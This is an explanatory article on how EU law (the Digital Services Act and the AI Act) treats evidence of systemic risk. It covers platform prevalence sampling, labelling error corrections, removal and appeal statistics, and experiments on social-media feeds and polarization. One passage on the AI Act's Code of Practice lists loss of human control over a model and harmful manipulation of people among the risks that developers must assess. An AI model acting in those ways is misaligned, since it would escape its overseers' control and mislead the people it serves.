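# What counts as evidence of systemic risk: online platforms and frontier AI models in EU law

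## What do the EU's two laws mean by systemic risk, and what has to be shown?

Systemic risk is a term from finance, where it means the danger that a whole financial system breaks down, rather than a single bank. The European Union now uses the term in two laws on digital technology. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms and search engines, among other services. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates artificial intelligence, and part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Under both laws, the biggest or most capable providers must assess the systemic risks of what they offer, reduce those risks and document the work. But the term has a different meaning in each law, so companies have to show different things.

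Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the financial concept to research on bank runs and market crashes, in which a failure counts as systemic because it spreads, as when one bank's losses cause another to fail. They find the definitions in the EU's digital laws narrow or ambiguous by comparison. The main consequence for evidence is that a company under either law need not show that a chain reaction could cause an institution to fail. Under the DSA, negative effects of the listed kinds are enough. The AI Act adds conditions about the model's capabilities and how far the risk can spread.

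### The Digital Services Act

The DSA's duties on systemic risk fall on very large services. These are platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains no one-sentence definition of systemic risk. Under Article 34, providers must assess any risk that stems from the design or functioning of their service, including its algorithms, or from the use people make of it. The article then lists four categories:

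- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or illegal hate speech, and illegal activity such as the sale of counterfeits;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, from freedom of expression to the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, or in relation to gender-based violence.

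A video app's endless feed can count as a systemic risk if it keeps children scrolling late into the night, even if nothing in the feed is illegal. The recitals of the Digital Services Act (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) mention interface designs that exploit the inexperience of minors or may cause addictive behaviour.

According to Hacker and colleagues, a common criticism of this approach is that an open list without a core definition lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what the term means. Without a core definition, two companies can also measure quite different things under the same heading and both comply.

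Each very large service must write a risk report at least once a year. Article 34 also requires it to assess its risks before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The company must weigh the severity and probability of each risk and consider how its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what a user sees next), content moderation, terms of service, advertising and data practices influence that risk. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

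The company then pays an independent auditor to examine its compliance every year and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Regulators can demand data, and researchers approved by a national regulator ("vetted researchers") can obtain non-public data to study systemic risk. The company publishes its risk report and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It may cut confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public versions, but regulators get the full text.

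The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, also publishes a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first overview, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on work by academics and civil society. An overview that only summarizes what companies claim adds no evidence that the claims are true.

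### The AI Act

The AI Act does define systemic risk, in Article 3(65), and its definition is narrower. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the companies and products that build on the model.

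High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of that part of the Code, they warn that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

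The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. An example of the first would be a chatbot that gives someone with little training enough help to produce a dangerous pathogen.

How much a developer has to prove depends heavily on how the word "specific" is read, and Hacker and colleagues set out three readings. If the kind of risk must be unique to the most advanced models, hardly anything qualifies, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the risk need only involve capabilities that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, large-scale discrimination and invented facts also qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but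 they conclude that an intermediate reading prevails, under which the frontier model must raise the level of risk significantly above what less advanced models already pose. A high risk therefore does not qualify if older models pose it equally.

They regard this as a mistake, and one of their examples is image models well below the frontier that let people make fake nude pictures of others. EU lawmakers have since addressed that harm with a separate ban. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, prohibits providers from marketing AI systems intended to make such pictures without consent. The ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly make such pictures.

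Article 55 requires developers of frontier models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The article is vague about how they should do this, so the detail comes from the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who adheres to it complies with the Act.

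A signatory gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can accept a short delay. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and include the results of all relevant model evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. External evaluators also test the model, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

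After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents within a deadline that depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The public sees much less than under the DSA, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny.

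### Four claims that a risk assessment can make

Platform harms have mostly been recorded already, while model harms are mostly predicted, but the difference is one of degree. The phrase "actual or foreseeable negative effects" appears in three of the DSA's four categories of systemic risk, and nearly the same words appear in the AI Act's definition. A platform that assesses a new function before launch has no usage records for it and must forecast, as a model developer does. A developer whose model has been on the market for a year can draw on incidents and user feedback.

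The same four claims can therefore turn up in either kind of assessment. With the video app and the chatbot as examples, they are:

1. A harm is possible or present. Some children use the app compulsively; the chatbot can give correct instructions for a dangerous laboratory step.
2. The harm has a certain size. A given share of young users lose sleep; an attack has a given probability and would injure a given number of people.
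3. The platform or the model causes the harm or adds to it. The feed keeps awake children who would otherwise have slept; the chatbot gets an attacker past a step where he would otherwise have failed.
4. A safeguard reduces the harm. A night-time limit on the feed gives the children back some sleep; a filter on the chatbot's answers stops the attacker.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the next. A single good example can establish that a harm is present, but not how common it is. Claims about size need a count or an estimate, and the rules allow wide latitude here. Under the Code, a developer may express a risk as a probability and a range of damage in euros, or as a word such as "moderate". Experts who disagree about a number can find out why, but if they only use the word "moderate", it is hard to tell whether they disagree.

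Claims about cause need a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the platform or the model. Nobody can observe it, so researchers use a stand-in, such as similar people who did not use the service, or people who had only a search engine and an older model. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 2 in 1,000 attempts at an attack would succeed with older tools and 5 in 1,000 with a new chatbot. The chatbot adds 3 successes per 1,000 attempts, so reporting all 5 as its contribution would overstate it. A test that shows only that the chatbot answered the questions correctly does not estimate its contribution.

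The choice of baseline also matters. On the reading of the AI Act that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a new model is compared with less advanced models, and those get better every year. A developer that always compared its new model with the previous one could report a small increase in risk each time while the total kept growing. The Code limits this somewhat. A developer can claim lighter duties because a new model is no riskier than an earlier one, but only if the earlier model went through the full assessment itself or reached the market before the Code was published.

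The DSA seems to require less proof of causation when a company assesses risks, because a risk can stem from the mere use of its service. If traders sell dangerous toys through an online marketplace, the marketplace has to assess that risk, even if the traders would have found buyers elsewhere. But cause matters when the company chooses a remedy, because changing the recommender system will do little about a harm that the system does not contribute to.

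Claims about safeguards are also causal claims, and the counterfactual is the same service or model without the safeguard. A platform that reports deleting millions of posts has not shown that users saw less harmful material as a result. The DSA requires "effective" mitigation, yet Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society organisations, list a lack of data on effectiveness among the problems with the risk reports. The Code's requirements are stricter, at least on paper. Developers must test whether their safeguards hold when people try to get around them. Their model reports must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do.

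### Three ways to check a claim

An outsider who doubts one of these claims can recompute the result from the same data, repeat the test, or compare the claim with what later happened.

Recomputing, the most modest of these checks, means applying the company's stated method to its records and seeing whether the same figure comes out. This catches arithmetic errors, undisclosed exclusions and definitions that changed partway through. It cannot catch faults in the records themselves. If moderators mislabelled half the posts, a second analyst will get the same wrong answer. Recomputing also depends on somebody having kept the data and being willing or obliged to share it, which is why the European Union wrote into the DSA's recitals that companies should preserve the underlying data and the data from tests of their algorithms. The AI Office can ask signatories of the Code for more samples than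 the five in the model report.

Repeating a test independently means gathering new evidence, for example by drawing a fresh sample of posts and having different people label them, or by having an external evaluator run its own tests on the same model. Agreement is then stronger evidence, because the two results do not rely on the same records. The Code requires evaluations to be "reproducible", meaning that the same inputs, code and conditions give consistent results, which puts the requirement somewhere between recomputing a result and repeating the test independently.

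Two independent tests can both be wrong in the same direction if they share a false assumption, for example by putting the chatbot in an artificial setting that real attackers would never face. To address this, the Code separately requires external validity, meaning that a result must be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Platforms and models also change often, so a test repeated six months later may examine a different product, and a different result need not mean that the original was wrong.

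The only way to check whether a forecast was right is to compare it with later events, and both regimes leave room for this. The DSA's recitals describe successive risk assessments that build on each other and show how risks evolve. Signatories of the Code must update a model report when, for example, serious incidents or near misses undermine its reasoning. They must also account for uncertainties in the assessment when setting safety margins, and the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example.

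This works reasonably well for common harms, because a wrong forecast soon shows up in the figures. It works much less well for rare ones. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% under the first forecast and 95% under the second, so it hardly favours either. Even ten such years have a probability of about 90% under the first and 60% under the second, and by then the model will have been obsolete for most of a decade. A company may also act on its own forecast by withholding a model or redesigning a feed. If the harm then doesn't occur, its absence alone can't show whether the forecast was wrong or the precaution worked.

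## What do prevalence and usage figures show about a platform?

Companies that say a harm on their platform is small usually support the claim with prevalence, the share of all views, posts or users that involve a defined kind of harmful content or behaviour. Most published figures are shares of views. Facebook (2019) compared the measure to air-quality monitoring, in which regulators check what percentage of the air is a pollutant such as nitrogen dioxide.

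Platforms also publish counts of their own decisions, such as posts removed and complaints upheld, and the DSA requires very large services to report on these twice a year. These counts record what moderators and their software did, so they are weak evidence of what users saw, though companies often use them for that purpose.

### How a platform estimates prevalence

The company first has to define the violation precisely enough that two reviewers would label the same post the same way, and decide what counts as a view. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, records a view when content appears on a user's screen. It counts views because a post that breaks the rules may reach a million people or nobody. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), an early explanation of the measure, gives a similar reason for ignoring how long a post stays online: hate speech that gets a million views in ten minutes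 is far worse than hate speech that gets ten views in half an hour.

The company cannot label billions of views, so it draws a random sample from its logs, and reviewers label each sampled view as violating or not. The estimated prevalence is the share labelled violating. If reviewers find 5 violations in 10,000 sampled views, the estimate is 0.05%.

Another sample of 10,000 might have contained three violations, or eight. Companies therefore publish a range, usually a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Even if every label is correct, 5 violations in 10,000 views give an interval from about 0.02% to 0.12%. That is too wide to show whether the problem has doubled since the last quarter. Narrowing it to between 0.045% and 0.055% would take a simple random sample of roughly 770,000 views. If the reviewers find no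 violations in 10,000 views, they can conclude only that prevalence is probably below about 0.03%. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit of this kind.

Companies can estimate prevalence more precisely with the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where they expect violations, provided they then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10% of views occur in discussion groups with a bad record and 90% elsewhere. Reviewers label 5,000 views from each part and find 20 violations in the groups and 1 elsewhere. Pooling the samples would give 21 violations in 10,000 views, or 0.21%. Weighting each part by its actual share of views gives 10% of 0.4% plus 90% of 0.02%, or about 0.06%.

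*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer version of this method, which the image-sharing platform Pinterest runs every day. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's moderation software. A language model labels the sampled items against the written policy, and each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because people do not report content they went looking for, so counting reports is a poor substitute for sampling.

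Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels confidential. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, publish some of theirs. The figures below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Transparency Report*, where Google calls the measure "violative view rate".

| Service | Violations counted | Earlier share of views | Later share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
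| Facebook | Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Instagram | Violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |
| YouTube | All rule violations except spam | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (Q4 2024) |

These figures do not show that YouTube is safer than Facebook. YouTube's rate combines all its rules except the one on spam, while Meta reports one policy at a time, and each company applies its own rules. Comparing a service with its own past is more informative, but Google has kept refining its method, so better measurement may explain part of the long decline in YouTube's rate, most of which happened before the end of 2019.

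Meta's figures are also global estimates, but the DSA concerns effects in the EU. If posts in one language made up 1% of views and had a prevalence of 0.5%, against 0.05% for all other posts, the combined figure would be about 0.055%. It would not show that speakers of that language were seeing ten times as much harmful content as everyone else. Companies could publish separate figures with little extra work, because a single sample of the kind Dobi and colleagues describe also yields estimates by country, though with wider intervals.

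### How labelling errors distort a rare figure

A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for random sampling error, not mistakes in labelling. When violations are rare, even a small labelling error rate can produce more wrong labels than there are violations.

A labeller's sensitivity is the share of violating views that it marks as violating, and its specificity is the share of harmless views that it marks as harmless. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.05% and a classifier (an automatic labelling program) has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of 1,000,000 views, 500 are violating, and the classifier flags 400 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,500 harmless views, which is about 1,000. The reported prevalence is therefore about 1,400 in 1,000,000, or 0.14%, nearly three times the true figure.

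In general, the reported rate equals sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence). Solving for the true prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0004 / 0.799, which brings the figure back to 0.05%.

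The correction works only if the company knows the classifier's specificity very precisely. Suppose it tests the classifier on 10,000 views that experts have judged harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags 10. The best estimate of specificity is 99.9%, but the 95% interval runs from about 99.82% to 99.95%. At the top of that range the corrected prevalence is 0.11%, and at the bottom it is negative, which is impossible. Dobi and colleagues treat the correction as optional, and Pinterest prefers to leave the main figure uncorrected and monitor the error rates separately. Dobi and colleagues report that their language model came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. That is reassuring for common violations, but much too coarse to establish specificity to a tenth of a percentage point.

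Errors also make changes in prevalence look smaller. If the true prevalence in the example halved to 0.025%, prevalence measured with the same classifier would fall only from 0.14% to 0.12%.

Meta has relied on human reviewers to label its samples. Two people may label the same view, with a third to settle disagreements. Retraining the reviewers can change the figure by itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement, not an actual increase in views. In the last quarter of 2025, the Instagram figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) again attributed the change to reviewer training and new review procedures. The published ranges were at most 0.02 percentage points wide, but the change in labelling shifted the estimate by more than that, so the real uncertainty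 is larger than the ranges suggest.

Meta also announced in March 2026 that AI tools would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In the following report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook was down by about a quarter or more, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Outsiders cannot rule out that the new way of measuring contributed to the fall, though Meta's explanation may be complete. Meta could settle the matter by applying the old and new labelling methods to the same sample. If similar models both moderate and measure, the measuring model may also miss posts that the moderation model missed.

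### Why removal counts say little

According to IT-Online, a South African news site, TikTok removed about 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 99.3% of them before anyone reported them. This percentage is called the proactive removal rate. It is calculated only from videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure what share of harmful videos TikTok catches.

A platform's proactive rate is the share of its removals made before any report, so it does not measure how much rule-breaking content stays up. Suppose two platforms each have 1,000 videos that break the rules. One removes 100 videos, including 99 before any report, so its proactive rate is 99%, but 900 stay up. The other removes 900, including 810 before any report, so its rate is lower, at 90%, but 100 stay up. Facebook (2021) conceded that its own proactive rate, then over 97% for hate speech, did not show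 what it was missing, and gave this as a reason to focus on prevalence.

TikTok nevertheless cites proactive removals in its risk report as a sign that its moderation works. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation in The Hague, reviewed three years of risk reports from five platforms in *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*. ECNL objects that TikTok does not give the total amount of illegal content or the amount that went undetected, and does not show that the removals were justified. The 184 million videos were about 0.5% of all uploads, but that share does not show how much TikTok missed. Removing 0.5% of uploads would be an excellent result if 0.5% broke the rules, but a poor one if 5% did.

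Recall, the share of all violating content that a platform catches, would fill this gap (it is 10% and 90% for the two invented platforms). Wei (2023) showed in a simulation that stratified sampling with trained classifiers can estimate recall efficiently, and then reported it for part of Reddit. The DSA's wording allows several ways of calculating recall, so Wei calls for legal clarification. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) discusses sampling content before moderation, to see what people try to post, and after it, to see what remains visible to users. Comparing the two samples would show what moderation achieves much better than a count of removals does.

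Changes in removals over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, and 175.3 million in the fourth, according to IT-Online. People may have uploaded fewer videos that broke its rules, or TikTok may have missed more of them. Facebook's removals of hate speech doubled in one quarter of 2020, which a company vice-president attributed largely to better automated detection, according to AdExchanger's *The Amount of Hate Speech Facebook Found on Its Platform Doubled*. After Meta relaxed its rules in early 2025, removals fell overall while violent content and bullying became more prevalent on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, so the removal figures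 alone could have been mistaken for an improvement.

The number of videos a platform removes is also a poor guide to how many people saw them. In the last quarter of 2019, 64.7% of the videos that YouTube removed had no views, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

The DSA Transparency Database, the largest public source on moderation, has the same limits. When platforms remove or restrict content, the DSA requires them to give users a statement of reasons and to send that statement to the database, which the Commission runs. Researchers can use it to study how often platforms act, on what grounds and how far they rely on automated systems, and Sekwenz and colleagues cite one such analysis. But the database contains only moderation decisions, so a post that moderators missed has no entry. Researchers cannot calculate prevalence or recall from it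 without a separate sample of what stayed online.

### What appeals show about accuracy

Complaints give some evidence about wrongful removals. ECNL collected figures for the first half of 2025 from the companies' DSA transparency reports. According to Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube users complained about 483,750 moderation decisions, and YouTube reversed 247,357 of them, or 51%. TikTok received over 3 million complaints and reinstated about 1.3 million items, which ECNL puts at 43%. Yet TikTok reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate across all EU languages.

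Both TikTok figures can be true, because users whose videos were wrongly removed have more reason to complain. Suppose a platform's software removes 10,000 videos, 9,800 of them correctly and 200 wrongly, so that 98% of its removals are right. If 150 of the 200 users whose videos were wrongly removed complain, and 200 of the other 9,800 do, the platform receives 350 complaints and reinstates 150 of those videos, or 43%. A high reversal rate among complaints therefore does not mean that a similar share of all removals was wrong.

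Reversals give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, since many people never complain. For YouTube that would be about 247,000 in six months, if every reversal corrected a mistake. Instagram maintains that some of the posts it restored had not been removed by mistake, and ECNL reasonably asks why else it would restore them. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online, nearly 5% of the number it removed. That would be hard to reconcile with its claim that 98% of removals were right, although the worldwide figures cover a different period and include removals by human moderators.

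In another, less demanding sense, "accuracy" is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a video up. If 5,000 of 1,000,000 videos break the rules, a program that removed nothing would be 99.5% accurate. The choice of denominator makes a large difference. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, but about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines "precision" as the share of removals that were correct. By the end of June 2026 this averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision is useful to people who worry about free expression, but it does not measure how much harmful content moderators missed.

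X, formerly Twitter, has a still weaker basis for its claim that the labels it puts on posts whose reach it has restricted are roughly 99% accurate. ECNL reports that users appealed about 2% of these labels between July 2024 and June 2025, and that X granted 1% of those appeals. Out of every 100,000 labelled posts, users appealed about 2,000 and X granted about 20 of the appeals. The 99% is the share of appeals that X rejected. Nobody checked the 98,000 labels that went unappealed, and many users may not have known how to appeal or thought it worth the trouble. By the same method, YouTube's accuracy would be 49%. X also uses the figure to support a broader claim that its measures are robust, but even if every label were right, that would be no evidence about illegal posts that X never labelled.

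### What a low prevalence leaves out

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) discusses the violative view rate under the heading "Measuring Success". The rate is fair evidence of success in keeping prohibited videos from viewers. But the DSA concerns negative effects on people and society, and for several reasons the rate may not reflect those effects.

Prevalence figures do not show how severe violations are. Meta acknowledges that its measure assumes that impact is proportional to views. A view of a terrorist recruitment video therefore counts the same as a view of any other violation. Reporting each policy separately helps, but mild and extreme violations of the same policy still get equal weight. A small percentage can also represent a very large number of views. If a platform had 10 billion views a day, a prevalence of 0.05% would mean 5 million violating views a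 day. YouTube declined to give the total number of views of violating videos when it introduced its rate in 2021, the NZ Herald reported, and argued that a percentage put the problem in context. Meta's estimates also exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, where an adult might approach a child.

Prevalence is an average over all views, so it does not show who sees the harmful content. Five hundred violating views in a million could mean that 500 people each saw one such post, or that ten people each saw fifty, and the second case may be far more dangerous if the posts promote self-harm. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* distinguishes views from viewers for popular posts, so a person who sees the same post every morning for a week counts as seven views but only one viewer. Facebook had ranked sites by their number of viewers. For *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular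 Content* (2021), The Markup instead counted every appearance of a link in the feeds of a panel of 1,315 users, and found that many sensationalist sites appeared more often than mainstream news.

Harm can be just as concentrated among the people whom posts attack. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and the six months after Meta relaxed its moderation in 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). It counted 1,800 violent comments before the change and 7,600 after it, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. This comparison alone cannot show that the new policy caused the rise. Violent comments made up only about 0.12% of the total, but they averaged 76 per politician in the later six months,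 so a small percentage can mislead about how many violent comments each target receives.

Companies have the logs to calculate such distributions. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compared the risk reports of YouTube and Snap with documents from US lawsuits and concluded that both can measure more than their public reports show.

Finally, prevalence depends on the platform's own rules. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and Google notes that the violative view rate rose slightly as a result. Relaxing a rule lowers prevalence, because posts that users still see no longer count as violations. Permitted content never counts, even where the DSA requires the company to assess its effects, as with an endless feed that keeps children awake. Each extra permitted video they watch adds a view to the denominator, so if the feed doubles permitted views while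 violating views stay the same, prevalence falls by about half.

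## Can platform data show that a platform causes harm to society?

In 2020, 231 million adults in the United States used Facebook every month, and Meta has records of what they saw there. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used those records to measure how often people see posts from sources that share their politics. For the median user, 50.4% of posts came from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. Even records this detailed cannot show whether like-minded posts make people more partisan, because partisan people also seek out like-minded posts.

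A correlation between using a platform and being worse off doesn't by itself show that the platform caused the harm. If teenagers who spend five hours a day on an app are more depressed than those who spend one, the app may be making them depressed. But depressed teenagers may also spend more time on their phones, or trouble at home may cause both. Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured, such as age or family income. Data on another hundred million users would make the estimate of the correlation more precise, but it wouldn't rule out these other explanations.

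Researchers usually address this problem with a randomised experiment, in which they assign people to groups at random so that, on average, the groups differ only in the change being studied. They often express the effect in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 s.d. would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

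### Paying people to leave

Much of the experimental evidence on Facebook and Instagram comes from a joint project by Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election. The lead academics had final say over the analysis and text, took no money from Meta, and published whether or not Meta liked the results.

As part of this project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They paid 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to do so for one week. Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. It also reduced their knowledge of recent news. The effects on polarization were close to zero,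 and for disagreement over issues the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations.

Leaving Facebook appeared to shift the sample's vote 1.16 percentage points away from Donald Trump. Even an effect this small would decide a close race if it held for everyone. But the estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, so it may be due to chance.

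A deactivation study compares using a platform with whatever people do instead. In this case, they spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps besides Instagram. Deactivation also removes family photos, news, groups and the algorithm together, so the study can't show which feature a company should change.

The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 530 ended up in the sample. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to match Facebook's users on party, education and other characteristics. But people who feel unable to give up the app, who matter most to a claim about compulsive use, would probably have refused the $150.

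### Changing the feed

Experiments on the feed are more useful for a DSA risk report, because they test a design choice the company controls. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though fewer uncivil ones on Facebook. Their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

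Other teams in the project reduced or removed particular kinds of post. Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of like-minded posts from 53.7% to 36.2% in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Guess also worked on an experiment that removed reshared posts, with about 23,000 Facebook users, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports experiments with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in which researchers removed political adverts for six weeks. For *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods.

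None of these teams detected an effect on polarization, which is fairly strong evidence that no single change of this sort would have reduced it in the United States in the autumn of 2020. But the experiments all covered one country, one election and one company's platforms, so they could all have missed the same effects.

The experiments may have missed some effects because the changes they made were small. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Participants' friends also kept their algorithmic feeds, which may also have hidden some effects. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) explains that people with a chronological feed still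 saw posts that the algorithm had helped to select, because their friends passed them on.

Meta also changed its ordinary feed during the experiments. Around the election it introduced 63 emergency measures, some of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the algorithm appeared to protect against misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticise them for not reporting the emergency measures. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the emergency period.

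For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the study, then by a rough calculation the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 units, which is 22% less than the chronological feed rather than 41% less. But the measures covered only part of the study, and the 24% comes from a before-and-after comparison in which a surge of false election stories may have hidden a larger drop. The criticism therefore weakens the claim about what Facebook's algorithm normally shows people, without reversing it. It also means that Guess and colleagues did not test the ordinary algorithm for the whole three months, though it doesn't establish that the ordinary algorithm polarizes anyone.

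### Experiments without the platform's help

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that rearranged X users' feeds, so the study did not depend on a company. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 participants used the extension for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For the last seven days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

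Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that seeing fewer hostile posts for one week made people 2.1 points warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder. The researchers equate this with about three years of change in American attitudes. But the confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be tiny. The study doesn't show how long the effect lasted, because participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment. By then, the researchers could no longer detect the changes in anger and sadness that people had reported while scrolling.

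The experiment shows that hostile posts can affect people's feelings, but it does not measure the effect of X's own algorithm, because the researchers designed the change themselves. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to one of the two settings and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks.

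Of these users, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved their views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The other 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, and switching it off had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility between parties.

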